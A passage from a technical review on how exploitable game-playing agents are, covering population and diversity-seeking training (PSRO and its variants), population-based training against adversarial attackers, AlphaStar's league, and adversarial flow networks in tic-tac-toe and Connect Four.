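Giving the agent itself a low $\lambda$, as Diplodocus does, creates a different risk, because the agent can overfit to its model of human-like opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if the modelled opponents favour rock, the most profitable strategy is to always play paper, which loses every game to someone who plays scissors. DiL-piKL reduces this overfitting by including stronger opponents in the model, but the model still does not include an opponent who is trying to exploit the agent.

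A human reference could help where people see a danger that a program misses, such as the threatened rings in Go. Jacob and colleagues combined Monte Carlo tree search with networks that imitate human chess and Go players. Adding search made predictions of human moves more accurate, from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go, and with some settings the program won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. These tests measured resemblance to people and average strength but didn't involve an attacker, so they don't show whether a human reference would protect a Go program from the ring attack.

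### What a good record against people shows

The records of DeepNash and Ataraxos are strong evidence that they would beat most human opponents. They are much weaker evidence of how the agents would do against a best response, because people use only a small part of the strategies the rules allow. KataGo also had an excellent record against people, but it lost 97% of its games to an attacker that amateurs could beat.

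Niemeijer's series is more informative because he could adapt, but 20 games gave him little time to find an unfamiliar strategy. The ring attacker, by contrast, trained on about a million games. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by hand only after studying that attacker's games, so a weakness can be simple enough for a person to exploit but too hard for people to find by themselves.

Luck and bluffing also make an agent's weaknesses harder to detect in Stratego than in Go. An attacker that won 55% of its games would prove that an agent is exploitable, but distinguishing that rate from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 400 games.

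A good record against humans is also weak evidence of which training method produced it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using what they call plain policy-gradient self-play. The agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 and led all ten weekly rankings in which it took part. An agent can therefore beat the best human players without R-NaD or a human reference policy. The experiment isn't a test of training without regularisation, though, because policy-gradient methods often include an entropy bonus.

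Ataraxos cost little to train, so researchers could afford to test its exploitability more directly by attacking it. The ring attack on KataGo used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and the same share of Ataraxos's training budget would be several hundred dollars. The attack could cost much more than that because Ataraxos searches at every move, but researchers could start by attacking its policy network without search.

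## Populations and diversity-seeking training

The Stratego and Diplomacy agents learned mainly by playing copies of themselves, with a regularisation term to stabilise training or keep play close to human play. Another approach is to train many different policies against one another. Researchers usually justify this by appealing to diversity, a word they use for several things that affect exploitability in different ways.

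### What diversity can mean

A single policy can be diverse by randomising its actions, which an entropy bonus rewards. Randomness lowers exploitability in games where a predictable player loses, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it does little for a Go program that misjudges a position.

A set of policies can be diverse because its members play differently from one another. If a player secretly draws one member before each game, the opponent needs a reply that works against the whole set. Let $\sigma_j$ be the probability of drawing policy $\pi_j$, and $u(b,\pi_j)$ what an opponent $b$ wins from it. Then

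$$\max_b\sum_j\sigma_j\,u(b,\pi_j)\ \le\ \sum_j\sigma_j\max_b u(b,\pi_j)$$

The right-hand side is what opponents could win on average if they knew which member they faced. The mixture is therefore no more exploitable than its members on average, and it is less exploitable if they have different weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing the same move has an exploitability of 1, while an even mixture of the three moves has an exploitability of zero.

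Go programs could also be mixed. The ring attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so it would win about 36% against a player who secretly picked one of the three at random for each game. An attacker trained against the mixture would probably do better, because people have beaten all three programs with rings.

Another option is to train a single policy against diverse opponents. This gives the policy a chance to correct more kinds of error, but only those that some opponent provokes. It is the most promising approach for a program like KataGo, which rarely meets rings of stones when it plays copies of itself.

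### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. The method did badly in most of the games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, but much of the research on diversity builds on it. Each player has a population of policies, which grows as follows:

1. Play every policy in one population against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
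2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks one policy, and compute an equilibrium. This gives each player a mixture over its population.
3. For each player, train a new policy to win as much as possible against the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 1. Stop when the new policies do no better than the existing mixtures.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that both players start with a population containing only rock.

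| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability of that mixture | Lowest exploitability of any mixture | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 | None that gains |

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) avoids the cycling of simple self-play because it keeps earlier policies in its payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, after adding scissors to rock and paper, it computes an even mixture of the three and stops.

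If PSRO starts rock-paper-scissors with only rock and adds paper, its own mixture is no less exploitable than before. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two policies is always to play paper, which loses every game to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest would lose at most 1/3 of a point per game on average. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's policies can achieve. They prove that PSRO never raises it and that it reaches zero after finitely many rounds in any finite game. But PSRO's own mixture can become more exploitable from one round to the next, so a designer who stops early may end up with a highly exploitable one.

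The proof assumes exact best responses, and the number of rounds it allows could be astronomical in a game like Go. In practice, step 3 relies on reinforcement learning. If learning fails to find a winning reply, PSRO stops as if it had reached equilibrium, even though a stronger attacker might have found one.

### Rewarding different results

PSRO might need fewer rounds if each new policy also had to differ from the old ones. One early attempt, rectified PSRO, trains each policy only against opponents that it already beats or ties with, so that it develops its strengths. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which rectified PSRO fails. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that wins 0.4 against each of the other three. Rectified PSRO finds rock, paper and scissors and then stops. Rock,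 for example, trains against rock and scissors, where it averages 0.5 and the fourth option would average only 0.4. The fourth option can therefore still exploit the population for 0.4. Ordinary PSRO would find it, because it would train against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, which only the fourth option beats.

Perez Nieves and colleagues measure diversity by comparing policies' results. Let $M$ be the payoff table, with one row for each policy in the population and one column for each opponent, and let $L=MM^\top$. They use a determinantal point process, a model that physicists developed for particles that repel each other. The process picks a random subset $Y$ of the policies with probability proportional to $\det(L_Y)$, where $L_Y$ is the part of $L$ that concerns those policies. This determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the policies' payoff rows.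 Two policies with nearly the same results span a thin box, so the process rarely picks both. The diversity of the population is the average number of policies picked:

$$\text{Diversity}=\operatorname{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{1+\lambda_k}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. A single policy whose payoff row has length 1 scores 0.5. Adding a policy whose row has the same length but is at right angles to the first raises the score to 1, while adding an exact duplicate raises it only to 0.67. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the population's diversity is 0, then 1, then 1.5.

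Their version of PSRO changes step 3 so that the new policy maximises its winnings plus the diversity of the enlarged population, weighted by $\tau$. They prove that this always enlarges the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that a player can obtain by mixing its policies.

The main test used a table of results between 888 policies for the video game StarCraft II, produced during the development of DeepMind's agent AlphaStar. Each player picks one of the 888 policies or a mixture of them. With a population of fewer than 50 policies, the diversity method reached a lower exploitability than self-play, ordinary PSRO and rectified PSRO. Its exploitability kept falling towards zero as the population grew, while that of the other methods levelled off.

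Perez Nieves and colleagues report that their diversity method reached near-zero exploitability in almost all of 28 such tables, each made from a real game. It also had lower exploitability than ordinary and rectified PSRO in Colonel Blotto, where players divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. In another game, where players choose points on a plane and need to cover seven separate hills, the diversity method reached an exploitability of zero, while ordinary and rectified PSRO got stuck repeating old strategies.

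In the StarCraft test, however, the best response is always one of the 888 policies in the table, so a mixture with zero exploitability there could still lose to a strategy that none of those policies uses. The ring attack on KataGo was a new strategy of this kind, and a table of results between KataGo's past versions would not have contained it.

### Why a more diverse population may be no safer

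Yao and colleagues object that a larger gamescape doesn't necessarily make a population less exploitable. The gamescape depends on which opponents are in the payoff table, and two quite different policies can have the same results against them. Rewarding unusual results can also train a policy to lose games it could win.

The proof uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has three extra options. Strong rock beats ordinary rock as well as scissors but still loses to paper, and strong paper and strong scissors work the same way. An even mixture of the strong options earns an average payoff of 1/3 per game against any opponent, which is the value of the game to this player.

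Suppose the player's population contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The best mixture of these guarantees only 0.2. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The player could add either of these policies:

- Strong scissors has the same results as ordinary scissors against these opponents, because none of them plays scissors. It does not enlarge the gamescape, but it raises the guarantee to 1/3, so the player can become unexploitable.
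- An even mixture of rock and strong rock has a new combination of results, so it enlarges the gamescape. The guarantee stays at 0.2.

The determinant measure hardly distinguishes between strong scissors, which raises it from 1.55 to 1.61, and the mixture, which raises it to 1.59. The same thing could happen in Go. If no opponent in the population attacks rings, a policy that defends rings correctly may have the same results as one that doesn't.

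Yao and colleagues propose comparing the policies themselves. They define a population's policy hull as the set of all mixtures of its members, and prove that enlarging the hull never raises population exploitability. In their method, PSD-PSRO, the new policy maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's mixture, $\mathcal H$ is the policy hull, and the average is over situations that arise in play. This KL term has the opposite sign from the penalties in R-NaD and piKL, because it rewards the policy for moving away from a reference. If no new policy can enlarge the hull, the population contains an equilibrium.

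The new measure can also reward adding a useless policy. For example, the even mixture of rock and strong rock lies outside the hull of the three existing policies, so adding it enlarges the hull without raising the guarantee. In the experiments, Yao and colleagues also measured the KL distance only in situations that arose against the current opponents, so two policies that differed mainly in how they defended rings would look alike if those opponents never built any.

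PSD-PSRO was less exploitable than the determinant method on the table of 888 StarCraft policies and in the game with seven hills. In Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, exact measurements showed it was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO, rectified PSRO and a version that trains several best responses in parallel. Eight-card Goofspiel was too large for such measurements, but PSD-PSRO won 58%, 64% and 63% of games against the three other methods, which is a gain in average strength against those opponents. The best weight for the diversity term differed between games, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it.

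### Population training against new attackers

Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner against one attacker and found that new attackers could still beat it. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the runner had trained against too few kinds of attacker. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), they tested population-based training by training new attackers against the finished policies.

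The method trains one main policy against $n$ opponents. The opponents share a network design and a goal, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen main policy and improving the main policy against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the main policy, so the total number of training steps is $n+1$ times the main policy's.

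Czempin and Gleave trained each victim for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. In most settings they trained five victims and attacked each one three times. They measured how long an attacker had to train before it did better than its victim, which reflects the effort an attack takes rather than exploitability.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed an average of less than 15 million steps to beat victims trained by self-play. Training victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally increased the number of steps attackers needed, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as populations grew. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as with self-play.

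Longer attacks reversed the comparison. With more training, attackers eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while their results against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think training against the self-play victims was unstable. If so, the later results understate how exploitable those victims were, since a real attacker could keep the best version from earlier in training. Some self-play victims were also hard to beat from the start.

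The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defending player knows which one is the target. The original game was too simple for the attacks to work, so Czempin and Gleave let each player send one of 50 meaningless signals on every turn. A perfect player would ignore these signals. With them available, an attacker in the defending role earned almost twice as much against a self-play victim as an ordinary opponent did.

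Population training largely removed this weakness. When victims trained against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents, attackers needed at least as many training steps as the victim to do better than its usual opponents, and they gained little even after twice as many. Two opponents worked as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push has only a few.

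This is good evidence that varied opponents can make an attack harder, because the attackers trained directly against the defended policies. But the victims did not search, the games were small, and Czempin and Gleave used only one method of attack. The smallest Laser Tag population had 20 members, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would come from replacing a copy with one separately trained opponent.

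### AlphaStar's league and a team of chess players

AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, trained in a league of main agents and exploiters. The exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. A KL penalty kept agents close to a policy that imitated human players. According to Perez Nieves and colleagues, AlphaStar's developers found that correcting an agent's weaknesses mattered more than developing its strengths, which is the opposite of the idea behind rectified PSRO.

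Because exploiters train against the current main agents, they are closer to adaptive attackers than a random collection of opponents is. But the main agents keep changing, so an exploiter's result against an earlier version does not bound the final version's exploitability. AlphaStar's record against people also does not show how much of its strength came from the league and how much from the human reference. The two could work against each other, because an exploiter that has to stay near human play is less likely to find attacks as strange as the ring.

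In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) used diversity to improve a chess program. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player. One player learns only to win. The others also earn a reward that depends on how far their average piece placement is from that of their most similar teammate. The reward pushes the two apart if they are closer than a chosen distance and pulls them together if they are farther apart. At exactly that distance it is zero, so the player is rewarded only for winning.

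On each move, every player searches separately, and a rule then picks one player's move. Choosing a suitable player for each opening gained the team 50 Elo points (an expected score of about 57%) over an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same total number of games. The best single player gained 30 points (about 54%). The team also solved more puzzles in five collections, some of which people had composed to mislead chess programs. In some positions only one or two players found the solution, so the players did not all make the same mistakes.

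More elaborate ways of choosing training opponents brought no substantial gain over self-play and PSRO. Zahavy and colleagues suggest chess may be too transitive to benefit from them. This explanation is plausible for average strength, but Go also looked transitive among strong players until the ring attacker beat KataGo.

Match results and puzzle scores do not measure worst-case loss. The puzzles come closer, but their composers did not design them to test this team, and an opponent may be unable to reach those positions in a game. An attacker could also target the rule that picks the player. One of the rules tested picks the player with the highest estimate of its own chances, and the rule used in most of the experiments usually works similarly. Suppose nine players misjudge a threatened ring as safe and estimate a 99% chance of winning, while the tenth detects the threat and estimates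 80%. The rule would then pick one of the nine players that missed the threat.

Another experiment shows how narrowly AlphaZero can learn from difficult positions. A smaller version of ordinary AlphaZero solved 4% of one set of 53 puzzles. When it could start self-play games from those positions, without being given the solutions, it solved 96%. It solved 88% of puzzles held back at random from the same set, but only 12% when it trained on one type of position and was tested on another. Similarly, training KataGo on ring positions stopped the known attacks but not attacks that used larger rings.

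### Diffusion policies and a poker league

More recent work has combined varied opponents with more flexible policies. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) studies racing and pursuit games with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Many learned policies for such games spread their actions around a single preferred one, but a car that could pass on the left or the right may need two, with nothing in between. DiffFP therefore uses a diffusion policy, which can represent several good choices at once. The policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

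The policy learns by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly trains a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. After round $k$, the new average is

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the latest best response. In practice, the program draws opponents from its stored past responses, so the training opponents vary even though every policy comes from the same training run.

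Karthikeyan and Pant report lower estimated exploitability for DiffFP than for three other learning methods used in the same way. These estimates can be misleading because they depend on the quality of the best responses. In the racing experiments, two of the other methods seemed to converge to low exploitability, but one produced cars that drove in circles and the other cars that kept leaving the track. If the learner that searches for a best response also drives badly, it will find little to exploit.

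Karthikeyan and Pant also tested DiffFP against opponents it had not met in training. In races with three to five extra cars, it crashed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for a rival method that also used a generative model. In a game where two agents try to reach a target without revealing it to an adversary, DiffFP won 75% to 79% of games against adversaries trained by other methods. An adversary trained with a population did better against DiffFP than the version trained without one. They report a 90% improvement, although they still describe DiffFP's performance against it as comparable. All these opponents had trained in other runs and never against the finished DiffFP policy, so the results show that it copes with unfamiliar opponents but don't test whether it resists adaptive attacks.

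In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit weak players. It trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as folding too often or raising almost every time. A transformer processes the earlier hands of a session so that the agent can adapt to its opponent.

In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.10 big blinds a hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from a set of new ones. With the earlier hands hidden, it won 0.54 and 0.52. An equilibrium policy won about 0.41 and 0.53 from the same players. Training against varied opponents and remembering earlier hands therefore together produced a large gain in average winnings.

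As evidence that this did not weaken the agent, Murgoci and colleagues report that it nearly broke even against a computed equilibrium policy. This is a weak test of exploitability, because an equilibrium policy is fixed. It does not adapt to its opponent's errors, and it profits only from those it already happens to punish. For example, always playing rock breaks even against the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, although its exploitability is 1.

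Adapting to an opponent may also create a new weakness. An attacker could fold too often until the agent starts bluffing more, then exploit the bluffs. All but one of the test opponents played a fixed policy, and the other switched between two styles every 50 hands regardless of how the agent played. Murgoci and colleagues calculated the most that anyone could win from each of the weak players, but they did not train an attacker against AlphaExploitem. When earlier hands are hidden, the agent plays a fixed policy, and the game is small enough that calculating that policy's exploitability exactly would take little compute.

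### Cost of a population

Czempin and Gleave's experiment gives the clearest comparison of added training and the robustness gained. In Laser Tag, training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps across all the policies, compared with 25 million for self-play. This was 81 times as much training, but an attacker had to train for only almost twice as long to succeed. The training needed for a successful attack fell from roughly 60% of the defender's total to 1.5%. The method was much more efficient in Simple Push, where two opponents only tripled the training and removed most of the weakness.

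Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation needed to train against a population is often acceptable. Opponents can train in parallel, and a defender gains little from more ordinary self-play once a policy stops improving. A company that offers access to its agent over a network can also limit how many games an attacker plays. These arguments are reasonable for a small policy network. PSRO needs further computation to measure results, because each new policy has to play every opponent in the table, and in Go each of those games would require a search on every move.

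A population for Go need not consist of full-strength players. The ring attacker used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, so ten such attackers would take 1.4 times KataGo's compute, compared with ten times for ten opponents trained as long as KataGo. The difficulty is making the attackers differ in ways that matter. A diversity measure based on results could count Tseng and colleagues' nine ring attackers as diverse because their results against the successive victims varied widely, even though all nine followed the same basic plan.

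## GFlowNet players in games

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a single policy that produces varied outcomes, each with probability proportional to its reward, whereas population training gets its variety from many policies. Researchers first used GFlowNets to propose molecules, because chemists want many promising candidates, not just the top-scoring one. Two later methods, AFlowNets and IFlowNets, use the same idea to play games.

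### How a GFlowNet learns

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. For example, it can design a molecule by starting with nothing and adding one block at a time. Every finished object $x$ has a positive reward $R(x)$, and the GFlowNet's policy should produce $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all objects. There are usually too many objects to list, so nobody knows $Z$ in advance.

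Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the process to water running through pipes. Water enters at the empty object, divides at each partial object and leaves at the finished ones. Let $F(s)$ be the amount that passes through object $s$. Suppose the first step can go left, to two finished objects with rewards 1 and 2, or right, to one with reward 3. Then 3 units flow each way, so the policy goes left half of the time. After going left, it picks the object with reward 2 two-thirds of the time. It therefore produces the three objects with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, in proportion to their rewards.

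A neural network can learn these flows by reducing violations of any of three conditions:

- Flow matching requires the flow into every partial object to equal the flow out of it.
- Detailed balance applies to single steps. It requires $F(s)P_F(s'|s)=F(s')P_B(s|s')$, where $P_F$ is the policy and the backward policy $P_B$ gives the probability that $s'$ came from $s$.
- Trajectory balance applies to a complete route $s_0\to s_1\to\dots\to s_n=x$. It requires $Z\prod_t P_F(s_t|s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t)$.

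The backward policy matters when several routes lead to the same object, because it divides the object's reward among them. For trajectory balance, the training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$\mathcal L(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z_\theta\prod_t P_F(s_t|s_{t-1};\theta)}{R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t;\theta)}\right)^2$$

The network learns $Z_\theta$ as an extra parameter. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every complete route, the policy samples exactly in proportion to reward. The first two conditions compare only neighbouring objects, so information about a final reward takes many updates to reach the early steps, according to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021). Trajectory balance adjusts every step of a route at once.

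### The link with entropy regularisation

If only one route leads to each object, a GFlowNet does the same thing as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Give a learner the reward $\log R(x)$ at the end of each route and an entropy bonus with temperature 1. Its optimal values then satisfy

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{s'}e^{V(s')},\qquad V(x)=\log R(x)$$

so $e^{V(s)}$ obeys the same equations as the flow $F(s)$, and the two policies are identical.

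When several routes lead to an object $x$, an entropy-regularised learner samples it in proportion to $n(x)R(x)$, where $n(x)$ is the number of routes and $R(x)$ is the reward. If two objects have equal rewards, but the first has three routes and the second has one, the learner produces the first 75% of the time. Earlier researchers concluded that entropy-regularised RL and GFlowNets are equivalent only on trees. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) restore the equivalence by adding a reward of $\log P_B(s|s')$ at each step, which cancels the overcounting. With this change, standard entropy-regularised algorithms trained GFlowNets about as well as the specialised methods, and sometimes better.

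*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) finds a second link, between GFlowNets and ordinary reinforcement learning, through the values of a policy that acts at random. Random play also appears in the equations for games.

For exploitability, the equivalence means that sampling in proportion to reward brings no protection beyond what an entropy bonus already gives.

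### Expected flow networks

A standard GFlowNet controls every step, but a player controls only its own moves. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected Flow Networks in Stochastic Environments and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, deal first with steps left to chance. Their expected flow networks (EFlowNets) treat every sequence of moves as a separate state, so the states form a tree. The flow then follows three rules:

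1. At the end, $F(x)=R(x)$.
2. Where the environment moves, $F(s)$ is the average of the next flows, weighted by the environment's probabilities.
3. Where the agent moves, $F(s)$ is the sum of the next flows, and the agent picks each step in proportion to its flow.

An EFlowNet's conditions have exactly one solution, which can be found by working backwards from the final states. An earlier method treated chance events as GFlowNet steps with fixed probabilities, and its conditions have no solution for some environments. Jiralerspong and colleagues tested both methods on designing eight-letter DNA sequences in an environment that sometimes replaced the chosen letter with a random one. When a few sequences had much higher rewards than the rest, EFlowNets tended to find more good sequences, and more varied ones, than the earlier method.

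### Adversarial flow networks

An adversarial flow network (AFlowNet) is a set of EFlowNets that play each other, each treating the others' policies as its environment. A game can have many Nash equilibria, but Jiralerspong and colleagues prove that exactly one set of policies satisfies every AFlowNet player's conditions at once. Two training runs that both succeed must therefore end with the same policies.

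GFlowNets need positive rewards, so a player receives $e^\lambda$ for a win, 1 for a draw and $e^{-\lambda}$ for a loss. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the player favours winning.

With these rewards, adding up flows can make a player prefer a move that leads to many draws over one that wins. With $\lambda=2$, an immediate win has a flow of about 7.4, while a move that leads to a position with ten options, all drawn, has a flow of 10. The player would therefore turn down the win more than half the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in complex games and corrected it by dividing a player's final reward by the product of the numbers of options it had at each of its turns. In the example, the ten draws then count as one draw, and the player takes the win 88% of the time.

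The correction also makes a trajectory loss possible. Let $z$ be 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss by player 1, and let $n$ be the number of legal moves at each turn. In two-player zero-sum games with alternating moves, the policies are jointly optimal exactly when some constant $Z$ satisfies the following equation for every complete game:

$$\lambda z=\log Z+\sum_{\text{player 1's moves}}\log\big(n\,P_1(a)\big)-\sum_{\text{player 2's moves}}\log\big(n\,P_2(a)\big)$$

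The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Each logarithm measures how much more often a player chooses a move than a random player would. For the equation to hold, player 1's moves must be more likely, or its opponent's less likely, in a game player 1 wins than in one it loses.

In each round of training, the current policies play a batch of games with some extra randomness, and the network then trains on games drawn from a store of recent ones. AlphaZero runs a search before every move in its training games, whereas an AFlowNet evaluates its network once per move, so it can generate many more games with the same compute.

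### The joint solution is a regularised equilibrium

Jiralerspong and colleagues describe AFlowNet players as quantal response agents. Their equation implies something more specific. Dividing it by $\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$z-\frac1\lambda\sum_{\text{player 1}}\log\frac{P_1(a)}{1/n}+\frac1\lambda\sum_{\text{player 2}}\log\frac{P_2(a)}{1/n}=\frac{\log Z}{\lambda}$$

The left side is the payoff that R-NaD gives player 1 when the reference policy is uniform and the temperature is $1/\lambda$. At the joint solution it is the same in every complete game. If player 1 switches to another policy $\pi'$, its average regularised payoff becomes

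$$\frac{\log Z}{\lambda}-\frac1\lambda D$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the games that $\pi'$ and $P_1$ produce against player 2. A divergence is never negative, so the switch cannot help, and the same argument applies to player 2. A perfectly trained AFlowNet is therefore the equilibrium of a KL-regularised game with a uniform reference. Its training method is new, but the solution has the same bias as other methods with a fixed uniform reference.

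The bound on that bias has the same form as before. In tic-tac-toe the players choose among 9 squares, then 8, and so on down to 1, so the NashConv of the joint solution is at most $\log(9!)/\lambda=12.8/\lambda$. At $\lambda=10$ this is 1.28, and the largest possible NashConv is 2. Connect Four lasts up to 42 moves with up to seven options each, and the bound at $\lambda=15$ is 5.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds 2.

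In Connect Four, the bias can make a player prefer a certain draw to a forced win. Suppose one move draws for certain and another wins by force, but only if the player then finds $k$ more exact moves, each the only one of seven that doesn't lose. The corrected flow of the winning move is the average reward the player would get by choosing its own later moves at random, which is about $e^\lambda/7^k$. This exceeds the draw's flow of 1 only if $\lambda$ is greater than about $1.95k$. With $k=2$, the player picks the winning move only 22% of the time when $\lambda=2$, but 99.8% of the time when $\lambda=10$. With $\lambda=10$, it still prefers the winning move when $k=5$, but not when $k=6$.

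### Results in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Jiralerspong and colleagues trained AFlowNets with three values of $\lambda$ and rated them in tournaments against a random player and an open-source version of AlphaZero. The AFlowNets always played their most probable move in the tournaments, so any variety they had learned affected only training. The table shows their Elo ratings, with the random player set at 0.

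| Game | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 335 ± 16 | 338 ± 14 | 231 ± 91 |
| Connect Four | 1,191 ± 64 | 1,700 ± 60 | 1,835 ± 155 |

A higher $\lambda$ helped a lot in Connect Four, as expected if long combinations decide games. It did not help in tic-tac-toe, where nearly all games between trained players were draws.

In Connect Four, the AFlowNets with $\lambda$ at 10 and 15 won almost every game against AlphaZero and were rated roughly 800 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 99%. But the AlphaZero program was weak. It ran only 25 search simulations per move, compared with 800 in the original program's training, and it sometimes failed to beat a player who moved at random. With two points for a win and one for a draw, the random player moving first averaged 8.4 points out of 50 against AlphaZero without search, 1.2 against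 AlphaZero with search, and none against any of the AFlowNets. The result is good evidence that AFlowNets learn Connect Four quickly, but not that they would beat a well-trained AlphaZero.

The second measure used a perfect Connect Four solver. On 10,240 random boards, the AFlowNet chose an optimal move more than 80% of the time after three hours of training on one graphics processor. This standard is strict because only moves that lead to the quickest win or the slowest loss count as optimal, so a move that leads to a slower win counts as an inaccuracy even though it doesn't change the result.

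### What these measures miss

The Elo ratings depend on which opponents took part. The tournament tables in the paper's appendix illustrate the problem, because the first player in Connect Four can force a win. The value of the game to that player is therefore 1, and any points it drops against any opponent put a lower bound on its exploitability. With 25 games per pairing, which is what the 50-point maximum implies, the results give these bounds:

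| Player moving first | Opponent | Points out of 50 | Average payoff | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=10$ | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=15$ | 20 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| $\lambda=15$ | $\lambda=10$ | 35 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The largest possible exploitability for the first player is 2. The player with $\lambda=2$ reaches this maximum, although it won every game against AlphaZero without search and scored 33 of 50 points against AlphaZero with search. The other two bounds are averages over several trained copies. Their spread is consistent with each copy getting the same result in all 25 games against a given opponent, as would happen if both players always chose their most probable move, so each pairing may contain only one distinct game. None of these opponents had trained to exploit the player it faced, so the true figures could be higher.

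The share of optimal moves weights every random board equally, but an opponent can choose which positions to aim for, as the ring attacker does against KataGo. A player that blunders on only 1% of boards can lose every game if the opponent can always reach one of them. A blunder on a board that no opponent can bring about doesn't affect the result.

The appendices contain no worst-case test. The closest tests are in tic-tac-toe, where Jiralerspong and colleagues computed the exact flows and checked that training approached them. They also measured losses to a random opponent and the share of optimal moves over all positions. The AFlowNet stopped losing to the random opponent in fewer than 5,000 training steps, but its flows kept improving for another 20,000, so an absence of losses to a random player is weak evidence that training has finished. Computing an exact best response would have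 taken little extra work in a game this small.

### Gambling on the opponent's mistakes

An EFlowNet averages exponentiated rewards over what the opponent might do, and this can make it gamble. Suppose a player has two moves. One draws for certain. The other wins if the opponent errs, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise loses. The risky move is worth $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ on average, so a sensible player takes the draw. If neither line gives the player another choice, the flow of the drawing move is 1 and the flow of the risky move is

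$$0.1\,e^{\lambda}+0.9\,e^{-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=2$ this is 0.86, and the player takes the risk 46% of the time. At $\lambda=10$ it is about 2,200, and the player takes the risk more than 99.9% of the time. In general, if the opponent errs with probability $p$ below one half, the gamble has the higher flow whenever

$$\lambda>\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a 10% error rate the threshold is about 2.2. At $\lambda=10$, an error rate above one in 22,000 is enough.

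A logit rule averages the payoffs before exponentiating, so a higher $\lambda$ makes it avoid the gamble. The table compares the two rules and adds two other cases. All the figures are calculated from the equations, not measured in experiments.

| How the player evaluates the risky move | Chosen at $\lambda=2$ | Chosen at $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| EFlowNet, opponent errs 10% of the time | 46% | 99.95% |
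| Logit rule, same opponent | 17% | 0.03% |
| AFlowNet, jointly optimal opponent | 21% | 0.01% |
| Trajectory loss, opponent fixed at 10% errors | 23% | 0.05% |

In the third case, the opponent chooses between a winning and a losing reply, and also follows the AFlowNet rule. It errs 1.8% of the time at $\lambda=2$ and about twice in a billion at $\lambda=10$. As $\lambda$ rises, the errors become rare faster than the reward for exploiting them grows, so the risky move stops being attractive. The danger therefore comes from a wrong model of the opponent rather than from a high $\lambda$ alone. At $\lambda=10$, a player that expects errors 10% of the time and plays its most probable move will take the risky move in every game, and will lose every game to an opponent who doesn't make those errors.

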